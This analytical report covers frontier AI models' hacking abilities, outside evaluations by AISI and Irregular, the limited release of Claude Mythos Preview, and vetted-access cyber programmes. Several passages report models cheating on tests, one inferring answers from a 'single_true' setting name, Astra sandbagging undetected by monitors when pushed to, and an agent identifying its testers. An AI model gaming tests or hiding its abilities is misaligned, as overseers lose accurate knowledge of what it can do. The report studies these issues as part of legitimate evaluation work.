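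These results match much of OpenAI's definition of Critical. But the definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the expert assessments describe two. OpenAI considered these assessments together with the benchmark results and judged that the model qualified. That judgement seems reasonable, but another panel could have asked for more targets before deciding.

### Tests by outsiders

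The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

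AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the first version had failed to do.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
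| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Sources differ on GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's original figure of 2 of 10. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change, and the table uses the later figure.

The difference of one run hardly matters, because ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Even the gap between 3 and 6 could easily be luck, since two equally good models with a true success rate of 45% would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved, especially alongside its other results.

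Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If so, AISI's first published results described a weaker model than the one already in use. Those results also made GPT-5.5 look equal to Mythos Preview, which helps explain why some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On that index, the released model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

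The simulated networks are easier targets than most large companies. AISI starts the model inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the model is not penalised for steps that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

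The outside capability test in OpenAI's system card for Astra came from Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Irregular doesn't plant flaws in these targets, and Astra found zero-days in products including a widely used database and an up-to-date mobile device.

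Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. Human experts' predictions of difficulty were evidently a poor guide to which challenges these models could solve. That is a problem for defining a threshold as success on tasks of a certain difficulty.

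Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI claims that Astra defeated a hardened browser and operating system. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI gave the model web access and dozens of parallel copies, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular found that Astra scored about the same as Sol on evasion (52% and 51%). A model that can break in but can't avoid detection would probably have more trouble on a real network than on AISI's.

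The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has joined AISI in at least one such assessment, of the open-weight model Kimi K3. According to AISI's summary, they found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. This is some official evidence that the best closed models are ahead, but it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview or Astra crossed a particular threshold. In its own September test of Astra, AISI checked whether the model would carry out attacks nobody had asked for, which is more a question of conduct than of skill.

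### What a success can establish

A working exploit for an unknown flaw in current software is the strongest evidence available. The software's developers can run the exploit to check that it works, without having to trust the AI company's benchmark. One such exploit proves that the model can do this at least once with the tools and time it had, but not that it can do so cheaply, often or against other targets.

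A benchmark success is weaker evidence, partly because the model may not have solved the problem in the intended way. AISI calls it cheating when a model acts outside the scope of its task, and warns that such a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that this happened in 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

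These rates are too low to explain large gains, but testers need to read the records of individual runs before they trust a score. For example, OpenAI examined one of its biology tests in which the model was not supposed to know how many of five candidate answers were right. It found that some versions of Astra had worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained "single_true".

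Cheating is harder to interpret on a hacking test, because much of hacking is finding unintended ways through computer systems. A model that steals the answer from a badly protected file hasn't shown the skill being tested, but it may have shown another skill that matters.

### Why a failure rules out so little

Suppose a model fails all ten runs on a simulated network. It could still have a success rate of 26%, because a model that good fails ten independent runs in a row about 5% of the time:

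(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

To be 95% confident that a model's true success rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 runs without a success. At 100 million tokens a run, those runs would use about 30 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The result would apply only to the network and set-up tested.

Test results depend heavily on how much computation a model is allowed to use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on AISI's two simulations, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computation brought roughly the same gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, no tested model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million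 tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 25 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

The risk of underestimating a model by ending a test too early is fairly new. AISI notes that older models lost track of long tasks and recovered badly from mistakes, so a larger budget usually did little to improve their results. Testers could stop early without missing much. Newer models keep making progress as the budget grows, and a well-funded attacker may be willing to spend more than a safety team does, so the attacker could reach capabilities that the team's tests missed.

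Some tests can produce an estimate only if they tightly limit the number of tokens a model can use. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over several years. Even so, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the figure. The resulting trend is useful for judging the speed of progress, but the capped results don't show the most a model can do.

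Evidence from a failed test can quickly become outdated. In April, no model had completed an attack on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial system. AISI noted that Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack such equipment. About a month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation three times.

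A model's safeguards can also hide its abilities. If it refuses to answer, its score falls, even though someone with a jailbreak might get the answer. AISI has therefore tested models with internet access and with the developers' hacking classifiers switched off, to find out what a capable attacker could get from them. OpenAI makes a similar correction in biology by counting refusals as correct answers. On one test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% level that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

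Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In an April experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, though this doesn't show that it changed its behaviour. More worryingly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without their monitors noticing. OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, and the finding isn't evidence that Astra held back in its hacking tests. But it weakens any future claim that a model is safe because it scored badly.

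A model's failures are still informative when it is far below a threshold. Two years before the Mythos Preview tests, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and a few extra tokens would not have raised them to expert level. Developers lose this assurance as models approach the threshold, when they need it most.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics argued that much weaker models could have found the flaws the company had presented as proof of the model's capabilities. According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of these flaws. This seems to support the sceptics, and if they are right, withholding Mythos Preview kept little from attackers.

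The word "recognise" matters because how hard it is to recognise a flaw depends heavily on what AISLE gave the models, and Epoch AI doesn't describe the set-up. Judging whether a short piece of code contains a flaw is much easier than searching a whole operating system for one, because someone has already done the searching.

Recognizing a flaw in code already known to be flawed is much easier than finding one in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), and five of them contain a serious flaw. A small model flags 80% of flawed functions, but also 10% of sound ones. If a tester shows it only the five flawed functions, it flags four and looks excellent. If the tester runs it on the whole program, it flags the same four along with about 1,000 sound ones. A better model with the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would report the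 four flaws and about ten false alarms.

A replication needs to test the model on sound code as well as flawed code, and to report the cost of the search and the number of false alarms. It should also ask the model to write an exploit, because Anthropic's claim covered both recognising flaws and exploiting them, and a model that can recognise a flaw may not be able to exploit it.

The sceptics have a good argument that Mythos Preview is not much better than earlier tools at finding flaws. Anthropic's own Firefox test began with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly used several AI tools on it before Mythos Preview. The new model then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools had.

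Other evidence for Mythos Preview is hard to separate from the effect of extra funding. Epoch AI counted the severe flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its programme for defenders, so people were suddenly searching much harder. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, which would do more to settle the dispute than another set of examples.

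Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but is uncertain whether it was one in finding flaws. It thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. A model that can build an exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI's reading of the evidence seems the best one, and it leaves Anthropic's case for restricting the model largely intact, because a working exploit is much more useful to an unskilled attacker than a list of suspected flaws.

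### How much rests on the developers' own measurements?

For Mythos Preview, outsiders have confirmed a large part of the case. AISI built and ran its own simulations, and Epoch AI's index includes benchmarks that Anthropic doesn't control. Companies that used the model also reported on it, but they were Anthropic's partners, so their praise is somewhat weaker evidence. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Curl's lead maintainer also had access to results from the programme and was free to give an unfavourable opinion.

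The claim that alarmed people most was that Mythos Preview could break into major operating systems and browsers with almost no help. Outside evidence for this is weaker, because AISI's simulated networks don't test it. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own research, along with whatever the makers of the affected software can confirm.

More of the evidence for OpenAI's designation of Astra comes from the company itself. Irregular's results support the claim that Astra is much better at hacking than Sol and can find zero-days in real products, but not the claim that it can defeat fully hardened targets, the ability that separates Critical from High. The public evidence for that ability is OpenAI's account of two expert assessments, in which OpenAI chose the targets and judged the results.

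Outside testers also depend on developers for access, which often lasts only a limited time. The version developers give them may not be the one customers receive, as AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview shows.

None of this suggests that either company invented its results. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the possibility that it was Critical, which would be an expensive step to take just for publicity. It withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, since some may still be vulnerable, and said it had reported the flaws to the people who maintain them. Those maintainers can already check the claim, but everyone else will have to wait until the fixes are out and OpenAI publishes the details.

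## Why was Claude Mythos Preview withheld from the public?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work. In the system card, Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason for limiting access. During internal testing, the model had found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them on its own. Defenders could use the same ability to find and repair flaws, but Anthropic concluded that wide availability could also speed up attacks.

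Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, after a short internal review. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company's researchers had been most worried by the model's ability to turn individual flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete one. One of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, said it could join three, four or sometimes five flaws, each of little use by itself, into a sophisticated attack (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Software makers who postpone repairs to minor flaws are relying on attackers not being able to combine them easily.

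### Project Glasswing at launch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme's web page, lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. A repair by one of these organisations can protect everyone who uses its software. When Anthropic later added partners, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

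Anthropic expected partners to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and try to break into their own systems. It promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, through Anthropic's API or three cloud platforms. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. A run of 100 million tokens, the budget in AISI's network simulations, would cost from $2,500 if all the tokens were input to $12,500 if all were output. The full $100 million in credits would pay for 8,000 to 40,000 such runs.

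Anthropic also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Its credits for using the model were worth 25 times as much at list price. The credits cover the search for flaws, but people, often volunteers, still have to check each report and repair the code.

According to *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's summary of the system card, Anthropic's classifiers monitor partners for misuse of the model's hacking abilities but do not block their requests. Anthropic did use classifiers to block requests about chemical and biological weapons, except from approved users. The main protections against misuse for hacking were therefore Anthropic's choice of partners and the contract they accepted.

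### A danger outside the policy

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy it had to assess four risks, and it reached these conclusions:

| Risk | Does the model meet the threshold? | Anthropic's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Hard to be confident, so Anthropic applied safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
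| Novel chemical and biological weapons | No | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Yes, as some earlier models did | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automated research | No, but Anthropic was less confident than for any earlier model | Not dramatically changed since its last Risk Report |

None of these conclusions ruled out a public release. Anthropic wrote that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if the model were generally available. It withheld the model because of its hacking capabilities, for which the policy had no threshold.

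This explains how Anthropic could judge catastrophic risks to be low and still think the model too dangerous to sell. Few cyberattacks would be catastrophic in the policy's sense. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a much lower threshold of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, which a cyberattack could reach more easily.

thezvi found it alarming that the policy had not caught the danger, especially as Anthropic already knew about Mythos Preview when it issued version 3.0 in February. He took some comfort from the fact that the company held the model back anyway. In his view it all comes down to trust, since a company with good judgement will act without a rule and a company without it will find a way around one. He's right that a rule can't replace good judgement, though a written one would have let outsiders notice if Anthropic had decided the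 other way.

### Did Anthropic publish its risk discussion on time?

If Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, version 3.0 of its policy required it to publish a discussion of how the model changed its last Risk Report. It had to do the same within 30 days if it internally used a model that it had determined posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, which critics argue was too late because the launch partners had received the model weeks earlier. In the system card, Anthropic explained its decision to publish by citing the rule on public deployment. If access for selected organisations counted as public deployment in April, it is hard to see why the launch partners' access did not count in March.

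Others reply that "public deployment" naturally means that the public can use the model. On that reading, the rule never applied, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier plan or draft. This reading is reasonable, but it means the policy doesn't cover a release to dozens of outside companies, which is an odd gap when some of those companies run much of the internet.

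The 30-day rule is harder to apply because the 30 days began only once Anthropic determined that the model posed significant extra risk, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. Anthropic published 42 days after staff began to use the model on 24 February, so it was 12 days late if it made the determination that day. If it made the determination on or after 8 March, or never made it, it did not break the rule. Anthropic had described the risk of sabotage as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers disagree about whether that counts as significant.

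The complaint about public deployment seems the stronger of the two. The delay itself probably did little harm, but a deadline isn't really binding if the company can decide when it starts.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's case for limited release has four premises:

1. The same ability helps attackers and defenders.
2. Attackers will get an equal ability before long, whatever Anthropic does.
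3. Defenders who get it first can fix many of the flaws that attackers would have used.
4. Safeguards good enough for a public release do not exist yet.

If all four premises are true, giving defenders early access is better than either releasing the model to everyone at once or keeping it from everyone. The premises are all empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. The conclusion also requires the value judgement that preventing attacks justifies delaying access for other people, most of whom want the model for something other than hacking. And it depends on the partners neither misusing their access nor letting it leak.

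The idea is older than Mythos Preview. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling who has an AI capability gets harder as more developers can build it, and that such control also blocks good uses. They urged governments and others to also work on adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from a capability at a given level of spread. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied similar reasoning to hacking. It used the term "differential access" for developers giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get.

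In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between learning what the best models can do and the arrival of the same ability in models that anyone can get. The buffer ends because the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. An AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this with nuclear weapons, which would be nearly impossible to control if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. She therefore rejects permanent restriction as ineffective and a threat to freedom, but supports short delays that lengthen the buffer.

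#### How much a head start is worth

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that other AI companies were one to three months behind and Chinese models perhaps six to twelve, according to Fortune (2026). He said the world had roughly that long to fix the flaws. The head start could be at the longer end of this range if the closest rivals also restrict their models, since attackers might then have to wait for an open-weight model.

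An invented example shows how the length of the head start affects the outcome. Suppose that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws and that defenders who have it fix 100 a month. Attackers get the same ability later and can use any flaw still open. One way to measure the danger is in flaw-months, where one flaw open to attackers for one month counts as one. If F flaws remain when attackers catch up, defenders need F/100 more months to close them, and on average half of the F flaws are open during that time:

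exposure = F/2 × F/100 = F²/200

| Head start | Flaws open when attackers catch up | Exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 month | 900 | 4,050 |
| 3 months | 700 | 2,450 |
| 6 months | 400 | 800 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 |

Immediate release gives defenders no head start. Keeping the model from everyone doesn't either, if defenders and attackers both get the ability on the day a rival releases it. The exposure is then still 5,000 flaw-months, only later. Delay has some value because people can prepare in other ways, but they have to do so without the best tool for finding the flaws.

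Even a one-month head start reduces exposure by 19% in this example. The speed of repair matters about as much as the length of the head start. If defenders fix only 50 flaws a month, a six-month head start reduces exposure by about half, compared with 84% at the faster rate. The example leaves out new flaws and assumes that every user installs each repair immediately, so it overstates the benefit of a head start.

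#### How good are the premises?

The ability clearly helps both attackers and defenders, but it may not help them equally. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* interprets Anthropic's assessments as showing that the model's most important advance was in discovering unknown flaws, which defenders need to do before they can repair them. Cheng and colleagues put more weight on writing exploits, and Epoch AI's review of the evidence supports them. Attackers need exploits, while defenders can use them to confirm that a flaw is real. The more the advance lies in writing exploits, the less defenders gain from having the model and the stronger the case for restricting it.

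In a passage that skybrian reposted, Anthropic's researchers wrote that AI will eventually make software more secure, but that "the transitional period will be fraught". The argument for giving defenders a head start depends heavily on this forecast. If attackers keep the advantage however many flaws defenders fix, a few months of early access will only postpone the damage. In April, there was little evidence for or against the forecast.

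There was better evidence that defenders could fix what the model found. Carlini said it had discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a server with a few pieces of data. Willison found a matching repair dated 25 March, in code that was indeed about 27 years old, which confirms one flaw and one repair. By May, Amodei was speaking of tens of thousands of flaws, only a small fraction of which had been fixed.

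Software maintainers were already busy with security repairs before the announcement. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, saying that AI-written security reports had changed within about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, was spending hours a day on such reports. Many of these reports presumably came from models that anyone could use, so attackers probably had some of this ability already. That reduces the added risk of releasing Mythos Preview, but it also suggests that Anthropic was right about how quickly such abilities spread.

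The premise about safeguards was likely to hold only for a while. In the launch text that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but eventually wanted to offer models of its class widely. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. By June, it considered its safeguards good enough to sell Claude Fable 5 to the public.

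According to thezvi, some people thought the model itself might be the safeguard, because a sufficiently intelligent model can tell when a user has malicious intent and can help defenders while refusing attackers. He thought the argument had some merit but was easy to overstate, because attackers can disguise what they want, and some people who ask for harmful work have themselves been tricked into it.

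Sceptics also pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 led to no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, such as thezvi's prediction of "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could use Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and Epoch AI thinks that wide access to the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners would probably have forced software makers to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

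A head start for software makers is only part of what Toner proposes. She also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive tools and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this requires only a warning that the ability is coming, not access to the model. IAPS calls on policymakers to support incident response as well as defensive automation. Toner warns that even a well-used buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

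### Computing capacity and publicity

Anthropic has said that safety was its only motive. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that some sceptics suspected the company couldn't serve the extra demand. OpenAI told investors much the same, according to *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu). OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for those investors' money, so its claim is weak evidence by itself.

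Independent evidence suggests that Anthropic's capacity was tight. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* notes that three days before the announcement, Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software such as OpenClaw. The head of its coding product said that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". Anthropic's website for Claude had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% uptime). Amodei has said that the company grew far faster in early 2026 than it had planned for.

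A shortage of capacity would explain why Anthropic kept the number of users small, but it explains the rest of the arrangement much less well. A company short of capacity can raise its price or limit each customer's use, and it has little reason to give away $100 million of usage. R&D World suggests that Anthropic was directing scarce capacity to its most valuable business customers. But many of the organisations it admitted maintain open-source software, and Anthropic's terms kept even the large companies from using the model for their ordinary work.

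The best evidence that limited capacity wasn't the main reason came in June, when Anthropic had enough capacity to sell Fable 5 to everyone but still reserved the hacking abilities of the same underlying model for vetted users. Limited capacity may still have made the April decision easier. Amodei says that withholding Mythos Preview hurt Anthropic commercially, but the loss would have been smaller if the company couldn't have served many more customers anyway.

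The suspicion about publicity is harder to test. Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he thought the caution was justified in this case. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes financial and regulatory circles still reacting to the announcement more than a week later. Anthropic had warned that the fallout for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe.

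Anthropic's evidence also had gaps. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos Preview with established programs that scan code for flaws. It hadn't reported a false-alarm rate for any of its hacking benchmarks either. These omissions make it hard to judge how much the model helped defenders. They matter less for judging whether it was dangerous, since the established scanners don't write exploits.

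The announcement was also useful partly because it was public. Most organisations that will face AI-assisted attacks are not Anthropic's partners and will never use Mythos Preview, so the warning was the only part of the head start they received. A quiet release to 50 organisations would have drawn less suspicion, but it would have given a hospital or water company outside the programme no reason to prepare.

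## How do programmes for vetted users work?

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI asks people to apply to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of cybersecurity tools. Approved users get fewer refusals on security work and, in some cases, access to models that nobody else can use.

Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for work that looks much more like an attack. It covers research into new flaws and penetration tests, in which a team, with the owner's permission, breaks into a system to find its weaknesses.

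### An individual's application to OpenAI

An independent researcher who wants access to Daybreak Blue has to secure their account before proving who they are. OpenAI requires a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and at least one physical security key, a small device for signing in. Someone who steals the researcher's password can't sign in without the key. The secret stored on the key must be impossible to copy, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI announced that the rule would apply from 1 September 2026 and gave existing members until 1 October to comply.

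The next step is an identity check, which includes a government identity document and know-your-customer checks like those for opening a bank account, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could improve other people's security. Buying a larger contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions for Red.

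In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, approval takes effect only when the researcher turns on a Daybreak setting before making a request. The setting is off by default, so ordinary work stays under the standard safeguards. Even when it is on, OpenAI may block a request that looks dangerous or send it to a less capable fallback model.

The researcher can lose access by removing the security key or turning off the stricter login, though the rest of their ChatGPT account keeps working. To regain access, they have to repeat the identity check and apply again, and they may be refused. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

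In a November notice, OpenAI told some Blue members that it had found a technical fault in its identity verification process and had removed their access. It apologised and asked them to reapply under the current rules. The notice doesn't describe the fault or give the number of accounts affected.

A company's administrator applies for the whole organisation, describes the work and names the account where staff will do it. Under the programme's terms, the answers on OpenAI's application form become part of the company's contract, so a false answer about intended use has legal consequences. After approval, the administrator decides which employees or projects get access. The company may not pass that access on to its own customers.

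Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Joining Daybreak doesn't change whether a customer has this arrangement. But customers that have it must set up an additional system, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber, the programme's newest specialised model.

### One request at three levels of access

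OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes the answers that different tiers gave to the same requests. One request was for a complete program to bypass a computer's protection for stored secrets and read protected data saved by a web browser. A thief could use such a program to steal data, and a penetration tester might use it to show a client what an intruder could steal.

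OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused under both the public safeguards and Daybreak Blue. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version available under Daybreak Red, answered. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had refused even though its users were also in the top tier.

Blue and the public version gave the same answer because Blue removes only one of the two kinds of safeguard a request has to pass. It removes the system-level checks around Sol, which can stop a request whatever the model would have answered, but keeps the model's own training to refuse. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less.

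OpenAI measured the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into a complete attack. These are the shares of requests that each version answered:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with public safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber under Daybreak Red: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red: 95.0%

This test, in which Blue looks almost worthless, covers work that Blue isn't meant for. Blue's benefit should come from defensive requests that Sol would answer if the system-level checks let them through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's announcement has no figure for how many of those refusals Blue prevents, though most applicants would want one.

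Red mainly changes which requests get an answer. Its effect on skill is mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. But Sol did better at finding flaws and writing reports on them, and did best on the standard version of the harder ExploitBench. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost marks on the reports because some were short and lacked detail. A team whose requests Sol doesn't refuse may be better off with Sol than with the restricted model.

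### How Trusted Access for Cyber grew

OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how the company then added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders. The original check became the minimum, and anyone who had passed it could apply for a higher tier.

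Access to the specialised models was more restricted. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government testing institutes, CAISI and AISI, to examine its hacking abilities and safeguards. Companies in the programme at that stage included US Bank and the security firms SpecterOps and Zscaler. When OpenAI later updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, it first offered the new version to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. The update raised the model's score on CyberGym from 81.8% to 85.6%.

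The Blue and Red tiers followed on 10 August, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company made some of the model's hacking abilities less accessible than others. The general version was for defensive tasks. In mid-November, Blue members still got the standard safeguards on Astra, and OpenAI said it was working to change that.

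By the end of November, OpenAI's rules let a Blue user get fewer refusals from Astra if the user's organisation also had Red approval. Blue alone was enough for the less capable GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the user needed Red itself. OpenAI seems to be keeping its newest models in the top tier and relaxing the rules for some of the others. If this continues, an approved defender's tier will determine how long they wait for an ability as well as whether they get it.

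OpenAI set stricter rules for GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November. It classified the model as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Early users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Red approval wasn't enough to use the model. OpenAI approved organisations for it separately, in effect adding an unnamed third tier above Red, though it planned to include all Red customers within weeks. API requests also have to come from networks the customer has registered.

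Meanwhile, OpenAI said that "thousands" of security professionals took part in the programme as a whole, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

### Invitations and applications

While a model is new, a developer that invites its partners, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing, can investigate each organisation closely and start with those whose repairs protect the most people. But an invitation list leaves out competent defenders whom the developer hasn't heard of, and gives them no way to apply. It also favours organisations that already have a relationship with the developer.

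Anthropic also has an application route, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the hacking safeguards for approved security professionals. In July, it covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company divided the program into three tiers on 6 October and added Mythos models to all of them.

In a large change from April, independent researchers who look for software flaws can now apply to use a Mythos model. They need an ordinary paid subscription and a government identity document, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. It aims to decide within two days. Successful applicants get the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a suspected flaw is real.

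Users need Red Team Access to develop exploits or test other people's defences, and it is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems whose failure could endanger the public, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfer systems. A company doesn't qualify just by operating a power grid, because most of its security work is defensive. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

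The table compares the programmes. The Glasswing row describes its launch in April 2026, and the other rows give the companies' rules as of late November and early December.

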